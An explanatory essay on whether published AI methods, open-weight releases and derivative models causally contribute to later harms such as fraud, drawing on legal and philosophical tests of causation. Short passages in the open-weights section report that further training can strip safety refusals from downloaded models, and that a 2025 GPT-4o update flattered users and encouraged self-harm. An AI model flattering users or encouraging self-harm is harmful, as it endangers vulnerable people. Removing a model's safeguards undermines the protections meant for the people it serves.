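# How published AI research, released models and shared tools contribute to later harms

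## Foundational AI work and the tests for contributing to a harm

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems almost always use methods, models, code and data that other people made earlier and shared, usually with no particular user in mind. When somebody later does harm with such a system, we may reasonably ask whether the people who shared that earlier work contributed to the harm.

A hypothetical but ordinary chain of events shows the difficulty. University researchers publish a paper describing a cheaper way to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. A company uses the method to train a model and releases it online for anyone to download. A stranger in another country alters the model to write convincing messages that appear to come from a grandchild in trouble. A fraudster obtains the altered model and uses it to message a list of pensioners, one of whom sends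 him her savings.

The fraudster caused the loss. Whether the researchers, the company and the stranger also contributed to it depends on what counts as contributing, which lawyers and philosophers have defined in different ways.

An AI model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The model's architecture is the plan for the calculations that use those weights. Training adjusts the weights, using a large collection of examples (a dataset), until the model does its job well, and a training technique is a method for doing this. Researchers usually publish architectures and techniques as papers, often with code. A hosting platform is a website that stores and distributes code, datasets and models. Foundational work means any of these things when later AI systems build on them.

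A model has open weights if its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer cannot recall those copies, whereas it could cut off a customer who misbehaved if it had kept the weights on its own servers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to give it a new skill or style. It generally costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, which is how the stranger in the example could afford it. The stranger's product is a derivative model, a model made by further training, merging or compressing another model, or by training on its outputs.

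The researchers supplied an idea that the company had to turn into a working model at its own expense, while the company supplied the model itself.

### The but-for test

Under the standard legal test of causation, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Most jurisdictions use this "but-for" test, according to Fumerton and Kress (2001) in *Causation and the Law*, and it works well in everyday cases. For example, a short circuit in a basement was a cause of a fire if the fire would not have started without it.

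The but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, runs into trouble when a harm had more causes than it needed. Fumerton and Kress describe a man, Jones, who drinks poisoned tea. Somebody else then shoots him, and the bullet and the poison take effect at the same moment. Either alone would have killed him, so by this test neither the gunman nor the poisoner caused his death. They also mention a case in which five people each put one drop of poison into a victim's coffee, and three drops are enough to kill. If any one person had held back, the other four drops would still have killed the victim, so by the same test none of the five caused the death.

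The pensioner's loss could easily be a case of this sort. If two other published methods would have served the company about as well, she would have lost her savings even without the paper. If several comparable models were already free to download, the stranger would have started from one of those, and the loss would have happened even without the company's release. If other people had put out similar adaptations, the stranger's made no difference either. Even the fraudster might have this defence, if a rival gang had the same list and planned to work through it the following week. Each defence is true on the supposed facts, but accepting all of them would mean that nobody caused the fraud.

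This result can arise in two ways. More people may contribute at once than the outcome requires, as with the drops of poison. Or there may be a backup, which did not produce the outcome but would have done so if the actual contribution had been missing, as with the models that the stranger passed over. Both conditions are often present with foundational AI work.

Describing the harm more exactly makes the but-for test count too many things as causes. A defender of the test could argue that without the paper the pensioner would have received a differently worded message, perhaps on a different day, so the exact loss she suffered would not have occurred. But the fraudster would also have typed a little differently in a different chair, and nobody wants to count the chair's maker as a cause. The pensioner minds losing her savings, not the exact wording of the message, and on the supposed facts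 she would have lost them anyway.

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, more sensibly conclude that the but-for test is a special case of a broader test. The but-for test gives the right answer when an outcome had no more causes than it needed, but it should not be the only test in other cases.

### Sufficient sets

The broader test starts from the observation that outcomes result from combinations of conditions. A short circuit burns down a house only if there is also oxygen, something flammable nearby and nobody there with an extinguisher. Wright and Puppe trace the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held in 1843 that the cause of an event is a whole set of conditions that together are enough to produce it. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea for lawyers, and the philosopher J.L. Mackie proposed a closely related account, using the house fire as his example. Wright (1985), in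 *Causation in Tort Law*, gave the test the form now usually cited, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". That form may not be original. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, which recommends the test to the Scottish courts, calls Hart and Honoré's earlier version largely identical.

Stated exactly, an act X was a cause of an outcome Y if there is a set N of actual conditions such that

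- X is a member of N,
- N is sufficient for Y, and
- N without X is not sufficient for Y.

An act that meets these conditions is a non-superfluous part of the set N. The third condition excludes irrelevant facts. If we add the colour of the householder's shirt to the conditions that were enough for the fire, the larger set is still enough, but it would also be enough without the shirt's colour. Unlike the but-for test, the definition requires X to belong to only one such set, not to every set that would have been enough for the harm.

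The murder of Julius Caesar is a good example if we assume that 23 senators stabbed him once each, that all the stabs were alike, and that it took 15 stabs to kill him. (The physician who examined the body counted 23 wounds but thought only one of them was fatal, according to UTMB's *CSI*, a page from a Texas medical school.) Brutus can point out that without him there would still have been 22 stabs, seven more than were needed to kill Caesar. Every other senator can say the same. Caesar would have survived only if at least nine senators had not stabbed him.

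Any 15 of the 23 stabs are enough to cause the death, but 14 are not. In any set of 15 that includes the stab by Brutus, his stab is therefore necessary for the set to be enough. One such set is sufficient to make his stab a cause of the death. The same is true of every other stab, so all 23 were causes.

The example also shows an odd result of the but-for test. If exactly 15 senators had stabbed Caesar, each stab would have been necessary for his death, so the test would count each senator as a cause. If a sixteenth had joined in, the test would count none of them as a cause. It is hard to believe that one more attacker could stop Brutus from being one of Caesar's killers. Mackie's version doesn't solve this problem because, as Fumerton and Kress observe, he did not allow overdetermined outcomes of this kind to have individual causes. Wright did, so his version is the one to use for a field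 in which several people so often supply much the same thing.

Under the test, the researchers' work was plausibly part of what brought about the pensioner's loss. The actual conditions include the method in the paper, the company's training run, the release, the stranger's alterations, the fraudster's decision to send the messages and the pensioner's trust in them. Without the method, the remaining conditions would not have been sufficient for the fraud, because the company trained this model by this method and none of the other conditions could replace it. This is a first-pass answer, since following a contribution through several intermediate products requires applying the test to each link.

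Suppose the hosting platform also held a second, equally suitable model, which the stranger would have used if the first had been missing. The second model should not count as a cause, and it does not if the test is limited to conditions that actually occurred, because nobody altered that model or sent messages with it. Fumerton and Kress doubt that this reply works for every backup. They argue that if "sufficient" means only that the laws of nature guarantee the outcome once the conditions are in place, then things that played no part in producing the outcome can count as causes. If it means "causally sufficient", the test explains causation in terms of causation. This circularity is a defect for a philosopher who wants to define cause without presupposing it, but it matters much less to an investigator who can find out which model the fraudster ran.

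They also object that the test presupposes a deterministic world, in which a complete enough set of conditions allows only one outcome. Four groups of people made decisions in the example, and perhaps nothing guaranteed what they would decide. One way to answer this objection is to include the decisions themselves in the set of conditions. Given that the fraudster sent the messages and the pensioner believed them, the loss followed. This settles the causal question but leaves open how much those decisions affect everyone else's responsibility.

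The test also needs a threshold, and this limit matters more for AI research. In the stabbing, some number of wounds up to 23 was enough to kill. But no particular number of grains turns a collection of sand into a heap, so there is never a grain whose removal would leave the collection just short of one. A single fraud is like the stabbing, because the money either left the account or did not. "The spread of AI fraud" is more like the heap, and "progress in AI" even more so. The test therefore gives no definite answer on whether one paper among thousands was a cause of either.

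On its own, the test also gives no measure of how much each cause contributed. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) adopt the test and use game theory to derive such a measure from it. The idea of degrees is useful here even if one rejects their particular measure, because it allows the researchers' paper to be a cause of the loss but only a slight one.

### Helping without making a difference

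Researchers may accept all this and still argue that their paper's place in the causal history doesn't matter if withholding it would have changed nothing.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky's *The Problem of Collective Impact* addresses this complaint, though not in connection with AI. Her cases are harms and benefits that many people bring about together, such as climate change and election results, where no single car journey or vote seems to matter. The complaint assumes that an act does not help bring about an outcome unless it makes a difference to it. Nefsky rejects this assumption, as well as the opposite view that every causal contribution helps, even a superfluous one.

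Nefsky takes a case from Derek Parfit in which 10,000 people lie in the desert in terrible thirst. Another 10,000 people, at the desert's edge, each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart. The driver will share the water equally among the sufferers, so one pint gives each of them about one more drop, which is too little to feel. If everyone pours, the thirst is gone. Nefsky holds that each person who pours may be helping, even though no one pint makes a difference.

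What, then, separates helping from mere involvement? Her answer looks at how things stand when the person acts. Suppose an act is of a kind that could be part of what causes some outcome. The act can help to bring the outcome about if and only if, at that time,

1. the outcome could still fail to occur, at least partly because too few acts of that kind take place, and
2. the outcome could still occur, at least partly because enough of them do.

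In the desert case, both conditions hold as long as it is not yet settled how many people will pour. Pouring is superfluous if the thirsty people are certain to get their water another way, or certain to get none. The conditions also apply to harms, so a person can "help" in this sense to bring about a flood or a fraud without wanting either.

Nefsky therefore distinguishes three relations between an act and an outcome that people often conflate in ordinary talk. An act can be part of the cause of the outcome, help to bring it about, or make a difference to it. In her view, an act that makes a difference also helps, and an act that helps is part of the cause, but an act can be part of the cause without helping, and can help without making a difference. For example, a vote for a candidate who wins a large election by thousands is part of what elected her, though it made no difference to the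 outcome. The vote still helped, as long as the result was open when the voter cast it.

An act can be part of the cause of an outcome without helping to bring it about. Suppose the passengers on a sinking ship each have a bucket and bail as fast as they can. The ship also has automatic pumps, which cannot fail and will start just in time if the water is still too high. The passengers bail fast enough that the pumps never start, so their bailing is what keeps the ship afloat. But no bucketful helped, because the pumps guaranteed before anyone began bailing that the ship would not sink. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, retells a smaller case of Nefsky's. A driver finds a parking meter paid up until six o'clock, after which parking is free, and puts in more money anyway. The police see a time later than six on the meter and write no ticket. Her money was part of the reason they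 didn't, but she was never in danger of a ticket for lack of money in the meter.

Fanciullo does not think the account succeeds. He changes the desert case so that the only other possible source of water is a machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Pouring in one's own pint now looks pointless, because nobody will notice one more pint if the machine releases its water, and one pint relieves no one if it does not. But the pint still seems to help under Nefsky's conditions, since the outcome is open and could fail to come about for lack of water. She could reply that the conditions concern too few *acts*, and that a machine does not act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to release a pint as a person would have been. That reply implies that the pint no longer helps, although it would do exactly what it did when the other sources were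 people.

His objection has force against its target, the claim that helping gives a person a reason to act. It is less damaging when the aim is to sort contributions, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as "acts of that kind". Suppose the spread of convincing fraud models depends almost wholly on whether one large company releases its weights, and a hobbyist publishes a small improvement in training speed. If both acts are of one kind, "adding to what is freely available", then the hobbyist helped, but if they are of different kinds, he probably did not. Nefsky's conditions do not specify how broadly to define the kind, so anyone who applies them to AI research has to choose a definition and defend it.

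A weaker test could avoid the problem. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, examines one proposed by Wieland and van Oeveren. On their test, a person participates in the group that causes an outcome if they add to the underlying stuff, such as the water in the cart or greenhouse gas in the air, and enough other people add to it for it to have its effect. Applied to AI, this would make anyone who added to the public know-how behind the fraud a participant in it. Nefsky objects that such participation gives nobody a reason to do or avoid anything, and seems to do so only because people tacitly assume that the addition is of some use. That seems right, since adding to a stock of know-how is easy and the researchers' complaint was that their addition did nothing.

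### Two readings of "non-superfluous", and a separate question about blame

Nefsky uses "non-superfluous" for what distinguishes helping, but the word also naturally describes a member of a sufficient set that the rest of the set cannot do without, and the two uses differ. Suppose that on the ship 1,000 bucketfuls were enough and the passengers threw out 1,200. Each bucketful belongs to some set of 1,000 that would have fallen short without it, so by the sufficient-set test each was non-superfluous, as each stab was. By Nefsky's conditions, every bucketful was superfluous because of the pumps. The pumps never ran, so they have no bearing on the sufficient-set test, but they matter under Nefsky's conditions because they were there when the passengers began to bail.

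Both readings are legitimate, but they suit different occasions. Wright was writing about tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, where a court looks back at an injury to determine what actually produced it. Nefsky confines her question to harm that people can still avoid, which suits someone deciding what to do, because they have good reason to care whether the outcome is already settled. Anyone who says that a piece of AI research "contributed" to a fraud therefore needs to specify which reading they mean, especially where somebody else would have supplied the same thing.

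On either reading, a person can contribute to a harm without being to blame for it. Fumerton and Kress illustrate this with a deliberately absurd accident. A man recklessly throws a stone, which knocks out a bird. The bird falls into a smokestack, catches fire, comes round, flies off and drops dead into a fireworks factory. The explosion shakes a flowerpot off a windowsill ten blocks away and onto somebody's head. The throw was a cause of the injury by any sensible test, and the man behaved badly, but the law would normally not make him pay for this particular injury because no one could have foreseen it.

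Wright and Puppe complain that lawyers have long blurred the two questions by using causal words for both. They welcome the American Law Institute's decision to use separate terms, "factual causation" and "scope of liability", in its latest restatement of tort law. Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) treats responsibility as having a causal condition and an epistemic condition, which concerns what the agent knew or believed. The researchers in the example could therefore meet the causal condition and still be blameless, depending on what they could have expected when they published.

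Separating causation from responsibility also helps to place the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. Wright and Puppe list, among the accepted limits on legal responsibility, cases where the injury would almost certainly have occurred through some other condition for which no one is responsible. They add that people often mistake this limit for the but-for test of causation. A person who relies on the limit can admit to having been a cause of the harm and dispute only their legal responsibility for it.

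## Published architectures and training techniques

A paper that describes an architecture or a training technique can lead to harm only if somebody builds a model with it and somebody uses that model. Any contribution by the paper's authors therefore depends on at least one product that other people made. In its simplest form, the sufficient-set test covers only the first act and the final outcome, and it can give the wrong answer when there are steps in between.

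Wright allowed for this. In a passage quoted by Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, he counts a condition as a cause if it is connected to the outcome "through a sequence of such instantiations of causal laws", and adds that this is the more common case. In other words, the test can be applied link by link. For a published method, this chain test has two parts:

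1. The method was a non-superfluous part of a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the model.
2. The model was a non-superfluous part of a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm.

If somebody altered the model before somebody else used it, the altered model adds another link.

### Two architectures, one of them used

Suppose a harm needs an architecture, a training recipe, computing power and a user with bad intentions. Two groups of researchers have published equally good architectures, A1 and A2. A developer trains a model with A1, and the user does harm with it. The developer never uses A2, but would have used it if A1 had not worked.

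A careless version of the test counts both groups as causes, even though nobody built anything with A2. A2, the recipe, the computing power and the user all existed, and together they seem to be enough, since with those four in place the harm would have happened one way or another. Without A2, the other three are not enough. The same reasoning applies to A1.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, shows where the mistake lies by writing the test in structural equations, each stating how one thing depends on the things immediately before it. Our example needs three equations. M1 and M2 are models trained on A1 and A2, respectively.

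- M1 = A1 and recipe and computing power
- M2 = A2 and recipe and computing power and not M1
- Harm = (M1 or M2) and user

Each step of the chain test uses only one equation. M1 and the user are enough for the harm, but the user alone is not, so M1 was a cause of the harm. A1, the recipe and the computing power are enough for M1, but the recipe and the computing power alone are not, so A1 was a cause of M1, which completes the chain from A1 to the harm. A2 has no such chain, because its only route to the harm runs through M2, which nobody trained.

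The careless version combines the three equations into one, in which the harm equals (A1 or A2) and recipe and computing power and user. That equation doesn't distinguish the architecture the developer used from the one the developer ignored. Beckers criticizes Braham and van Hees for this, because their game-theoretic version of the test connects people's choices directly to the outcome. In his example, two assassins fire at a man, one slightly sooner than the other, and the second bullet reaches him when he is already dead. The one-step test counts both assassins as causes of the death, while the chain test counts only the one whose bullet killed him.

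Fumerton and Kress base their doubts about backups on a case that Wright discussed. A ship cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed across the channel, and a second bridge has collapsed further upriver. Wright held that the second collapse did not cause the delay, because the ship never got that far. Fumerton and Kress reply that the blockage at the second bridge, a ship below it and the lack of another route together guarantee that the ship will not arrive, whatever happened at the first bridge. A2 is in the position of the second bridge. Wright and Puppe answer that a failed cause of this kind belongs to a set of conditions that would together be sufficient, but some of those conditions never occurred. For A2, the missing condition is a trained model.

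*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* gives an even closer parallel, taken from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. One man loads a gun for a second man, who does not fire it. A third man loads his own gun and shoots a prisoner dead. The man who loaded the unused gun did not cause the death. If the second man would have fired had the third not done so, the loaded gun is a real backup, as A2 is. The first man's loading is then part of a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, but not under the chain test, because any set in which his loading mattered would have to include a shot from the second man, who never fired. Whether a backup like A2 reduces the responsibility of A1's authors is a separate question.

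One could also apply the but-for test to each link in turn. Eriksson (2019), in *Omitting to Emit*, does this for greenhouse gas emissions from global supply chains. He counts an act as a cause of emissions if a series of but-for steps connects them, so the people who extract a car's raw materials, assemble it, sell it and buy it can all be joint causes. AI development resembles a supply chain, and the approach works as long as nobody could have replaced the missing product in time. In our example, though, the developer would have trained M2 if there had been no M1, and the harm would still have happened, so the second link fails the test. Eriksson defends his account against cases with backups of this kind. The sufficient-set version needs no such defence, which is a good reason to prefer it in a field with so many near-substitutes.

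### Does causation carry across every link?

The chain test assumes that if A1 caused the model and the model caused the harm, then A1 caused the harm. Philosophers call a relation transitive if it carries over in this way, as "taller than" does but "friend of" does not. Causation usually seems transitive, but some cases don't seem to fit.

Suppose that the researchers who wrote A1 become worried and decide not to publish it. The developer trains M2 on A2 instead, and the user does the same harm with M2. According to the equations, the absence of M1 was a necessary part of the conditions that produced M2, and the absence of A1 explains the absence of M1. Every link passes, so the chain test counts the decision not to publish as a cause of the harm, just as it would have counted publication. If so, the researchers contribute to the harm whatever they do, and advice to hold back dangerous work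 would be pointless.

Beckers found the same flaw in the case of the assassins. If the first assassin holds his fire and the second kills the victim, the plain chain test counts holding fire as a cause of the death. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* rightly calls this absurd.

Beckers repairs the test by adding a condition about the route from the act to the outcome, where a route is a list of the things it passes through, whether present or absent. An act counts as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have led to the outcome by the same route or a shortened version of it. Publishing A1 led to the harm through M1. Withholding it would have led to the harm through M1's absence and then M2, which is a longer route, so publication still counts as a cause. If the authors instead withhold A1, the harm follows that longer route. Publishing would have led to the harm through M1 alone,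 which is a shortened version of the route through M1 and M2, so withholding is not a cause.

The repair has a drawback, which an example from Beckers's earlier work illustrates. Jones injects a hospital patient he dislikes with a medicine to which he knows the patient is allergic, and the patient dies of the reaction. Jones did not know that the patient was about to die of a rare disease, which the medicine would have treated. Beckers wanted the injection to count as a cause of the death, and it surely was one. Under the later definition, whether it counts depends on how one writes the equations. If the disease has its own step, the injection counts. If the equation for the death says only that the patient also dies without the injection, the alternative leads directly to the death. That makes it a shortened version of every route, so the injection no longer counts. Beckers had criticised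 Halpern and Pearl's definition because adding a step of this sort changes the result.

This matters less for AI research than for hospital murders, because the steps in AI research are mostly separate things that somebody made, such as a paper, a model or an altered model, and we can list them without much argument. The plain chain test is enough when somebody published a method and somebody else used it. The extra condition is worth adding when the supposed contribution is an omission.

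### The transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all of today's chatbots. Vaswani, Shazeer, Parmar and colleagues (2017), most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* as a better way to translate between languages. Many of the leading language systems of the time were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. For each word, a transformer weights every other word the calculation may draw on by its relevance. This method, called attention, was already a few years old. During training, a transformer can do these calculations for all the words of a text at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel.

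Developers soon built on the published transformer architecture. In 2018 OpenAI used it for its first GPT model, and Google used it for BERT, a model that helped computers classify and search text. Meta used it for Llama, a family of models first released in 2023.

Suppose a fraudster uses an altered copy of Llama. The transformer architecture contributed to Llama, because Meta's data, chips and money would not have produced that model without a design, and Meta used this one. Llama contributed in the same way to the altered copy, and the copy to the fraud. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, therefore contributed to the fraud. By the same reasoning, it contributed to nearly every other harm anyone has done with a modern chatbot, and to nearly every benefit.

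Fumerton and Kress conclude that it is foolish to expect purely factual causation to narrow down the causes of an event very much, and that we mostly have to narrow them down by judging responsibility. In their example, a railwayman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide. His failure was part of a set of conditions sufficient for the collision, but so was the fact that Bill Gates was not standing behind him checking his work, and the list of such causes has no end. Their conclusion seems right for the transformer too, so the test may still be useful even though it counts so many things as causes.

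The chain test also treats small inventions like large ones. Touvron, Lavril, Izacard and colleagues (2023) described the first Llama models in *LLaMA* and listed their changes to the original transformer, with the source of each. One was RMSNorm, a method two other researchers had published in 2019 for keeping the numbers inside the network to a manageable size with less computation. Others changed the form of certain calculations and the way the model keeps track of word order. Few people outside the field have heard of the papers that introduced these methods, but Meta built each method into Llama, and each passes the test as clearly as the transformer does.

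### GRPO and the reasoning models

A training technique leaves less obvious traces in a finished model than an architecture does. One example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO works roughly like this:

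1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A scoring program or another model gives each answer a score.
3. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely, while limiting how far the model can move at once.

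If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the results are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The common earlier method, published by OpenAI researchers in 2017, needed a second model to estimate how well an answer was likely to do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computer memory.

DeepSeek then used GRPO to train R1, a model that works through problems at length before it answers, and released R1 with open weights in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team also used GRPO for its own mathematical and reasoning models. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. It did not run GRPO on these smaller models, but the chain test still covers them because GRPO helped produce R1, which helped produce the examples used to train them.

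The test does not link every later model to GRPO. In the same month that DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained with a different reinforcement-learning method. A harm done with Kimi k1.5 has no link to GRPO through its main training method. A2 also has a real counterpart. In the same month as the GRPO paper, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer, Gallé and colleagues, 2024) recommended a similar method that compares each answer with the average of the other answers in its group. DeepSeek did not use that method for R1, so *Back to Basics* did not contribute through R1's training to any harm done with R1, however well its method might have worked.

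GRPO also shows another way a causal chain can look complete when it is not. Suppose one criminal uses a small model descended from R1 to write a convincing fake letter from a bank, and another uses it to plan a 30-step break-in to a hospital's computers. GRPO helped produce the model, and the model helped produce both crimes. But the Llama and Qwen models could write a good letter before DeepSeek fine-tuned them. R1 mainly gave them the habit of working through long problems, which is likely to matter more for the break-in than for the letter.

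Wright and Puppe hold that, for scientific and legal purposes, causes and effects are properties of events rather than whole events. The causal chain should therefore follow the property that mattered to each harm. The model's fluency mattered to the letter and came from its original training, so GRPO was unnecessary for the letter. The model's ability to carry out a long plan mattered to the break-in and came at least partly from the examples that R1 had supplied, so GRPO probably contributed to the break-in. That the fluency did come from another source is a stronger defence of GRPO than the excuse that a backup could have supplied it.

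Investigators may find it difficult to establish which part of a model's training gave it a particular ability. They can usually identify the model's architecture from its files, but finding out whether a criminal's plan depended on one stage of training might require comparing the model with a version that skipped that stage, and such a version often does not exist.

### How much one paper adds

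The chain test cannot show how much a paper added. Two studies have tried to measure how much of the improvement in language models came from better methods rather than larger computers, and how much came from particular inventions.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, all on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They fitted an equation relating each result to the model's size, the amount of training data and the year. They used the year as a proxy for better methods, since greater computing power can't explain why a newer model does as well as an older one that used more. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. They also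 estimated that the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual pace. Even so, they attributed most of the improvement in performance over the period to greater computing power.

A statistical fit of this kind cannot show how much most of the individual inventions contributed, so Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without important inventions from 2012 to 2023 and measured the difference. The inventions they tested explained less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency, and they estimated from other people's papers that the untested ones explained less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than a hundredfold. The earlier study implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient over the same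 period, so most of that gain remains unexplained.

The researchers found much of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing used, but the benefit of most other inventions they tested did not grow much. By extending these trends to the largest models of the period, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from the move from LSTMs to transformers.

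The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on a long extrapolation from small experiments. The finding that an invention has no fixed share of progress is more robust. The transformer, for example, helped a company training an enormous model far more than a student training a small one. A claim that a paper was responsible for 5% of AI progress is therefore incomplete without the scale and the baseline for comparison.

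We can use made-up numbers to estimate roughly what these studies imply for a minor paper among thousands. Suppose that 1,000 minor papers contributed equally to a tenfold gain in efficiency. Each then improved efficiency by about 0.23%, because 1.0023 to the power of 1,000 is about ten. If efficiency doubles every eight months, that improvement is worth about 19 hours of progress. The true shares are surely very uneven, and many papers must have contributed nothing because nobody used them.

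Both studies measure how much compute a model needs to learn to predict text, not harm. They therefore provide little evidence about later stages of training such as GRPO, and none about whether a more efficient model is more dangerous. A paper that accounts for a tiny share of the field's progress can still be a cause of a particular harm. RMSNorm, for example, is part of Llama, even though its share of all progress may be very small.

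### When the outcome has no threshold

People who worry that research contributes to harm often mean that it adds to "AI risk", the overall danger from increasingly capable systems, rather than to a single fraud or break-in. The sufficient-set test is hard to apply to such a broad outcome.

The test requires that a threshold exist, but we do not need to know where it lies. Each stab was a cause of Caesar's death whether it took 10 stabs or 20 to kill him. AI risk, like the heap of sand, has no threshold, so no minor paper is a necessary part of any set that is sufficient for AI risk. Therefore, under the test, no minor paper is a cause of AI risk.

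When an outcome has a clear threshold, such as a model reaching a fixed score on a test of hacking skill, it is fair to argue that some paper must make the difference in reaching it, and that every author therefore runs a small risk of having written that paper. The argument fails when the outcome is vague, because there is no threshold to reach.

A different account of causation does not need a threshold. In 2000 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event influences another if changes in whether, when or how the first occurs would change whether, when or how the second occurs. An event causes another if a chain of such influences connects them. On this account, a researcher cannot deny that her minor paper contributed to AI risk by pointing out that the risk would exist without it. If the paper brought the field's later models forward by 19 hours, it influenced when the risk arose,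 which is enough to make it a cause.

This standard is rather too loose, since it counts even the maker of the fraudster's chair as a cause. Fumerton and Kress mention a pedestrian who stands near a shooting and exerts a slight gravitational pull on the bullet. Lewis answered that we may ignore differences that are small compared with the others, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it.

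Drawing a line between major and minor contributions works well for the pedestrian, because he contributed far less than the gunman. Research papers make contributions of every size, from the transformer through GRPO and RMSNorm down to a paper that corrects a misprint in another paper, with no obvious gap where we could draw the line. Wherever we draw it, a paper just above will hardly differ from one just below. The question of whether a minor paper caused AI risk therefore has no definite answer.

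There are two possible reasons to count minor papers as causes. First, if only major inventions count, the progress that came from minor ones has no cause, which is odd. The results of Gundlach and colleagues make the share of progress left without a cause smaller than it would be if progress were evenly spread, but they do not eliminate it. Second, if the best way to reduce the risk were for thousands of researchers each to hold back a little, it would be useful to treat each of their papers as a cause. This second reason is weak, because usefulness is no evidence that a paper is a cause, and people who dislike the policy will simply set a different threshold. Estimating how large a paper's influence probably was is more informative than arguing about whether to call it a cause.

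The choice of outcome can reverse the ranking of two papers. If the outcome is a break-in carried out with a version of Llama, "Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" contributed to it, because the model uses the paper's method, RMSNorm. A paper introducing a much more important technique that Meta did not use, directly or indirectly, contributed nothing. If the outcome is AI risk as a whole, the paper with the more important technique has much more influence, and it is unclear whether the RMSNorm paper counts at all. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, contributed to both outcomes, since a gain worth nearly two years of progress is hard to dismiss as negligible. A researcher who says "my method isn't in the model that did this" may therefore have fully answered the question about the break-in without addressing the wider risk.

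## Released model weights

Someone who has only a published method still has to train a model, but the stranger in the pensioner's case could download one that the company had already trained.

### What the weights add

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often publish a model's weights but keep back the training data or the code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but anyone with a suitable computer can use the weights to get a working system the same day. A copy costs almost nothing to make and works exactly as well as the original.

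Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can change them. Developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate filters that check what users type and what the model answers. A user who runs the model themselves can leave out the filters. The refusals are part of the weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that people can remove them much more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work tedious. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while training it for something harmless, and standard checks often missed the change.

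Developers also cannot take back model weights once they have released them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not roll back those copies or see what people were doing with them.

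Releasing a model's weights changes which conditions are together sufficient for a later harm. Misuse of a hosted model requires that the developer has not yet cut off the user, so the developer's conduct after launch helps explain the harm. With a downloaded copy, the developer's involvement normally ends at release, so arguments about precautions for open models concentrate on the period before it.

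A licence can forbid particular uses of a model, but it can be hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users put them to military use anyway.

### Family trees

Most released models are derived from other released models, and their makers often record which ones. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models. Uploaders there can name the "parent" their model came from and say how they made it. They may have fine-tuned the parent, merged it with another model, attached a small add-on called an adapter, or quantized it, which means storing the weights less precisely so the model runs on a cheaper computer.

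One example is the family of models that began with IBM's Granite 3.1 language model. It had 147 members over five generations, including the original. IBM's model had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the 18 had children. Some other families reached nearly 40 generations.

Long lines of successive fine-tunes are rare. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 recorded links from a parent model to a fine-tuned child. Only about a fifth of those children also had a recorded grandparent (40,922), and about 6% had a recorded great-grandparent (10,965). The total number of links depends heavily on which links are counted. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot of about the same size and reported roughly 3.02 million links, including merges, adapters and quantized copies.

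Models derived from a released model do not always keep the developer's licence conditions. In about 15% of 320,065 recorded cases where one model was derived from another, the derivative had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the licence too. When makers of derivatives replaced it, they most often chose licences without these terms. Derivatives also tended to have less documentation, and on average a parent's description was about twice as long as its derivative's.

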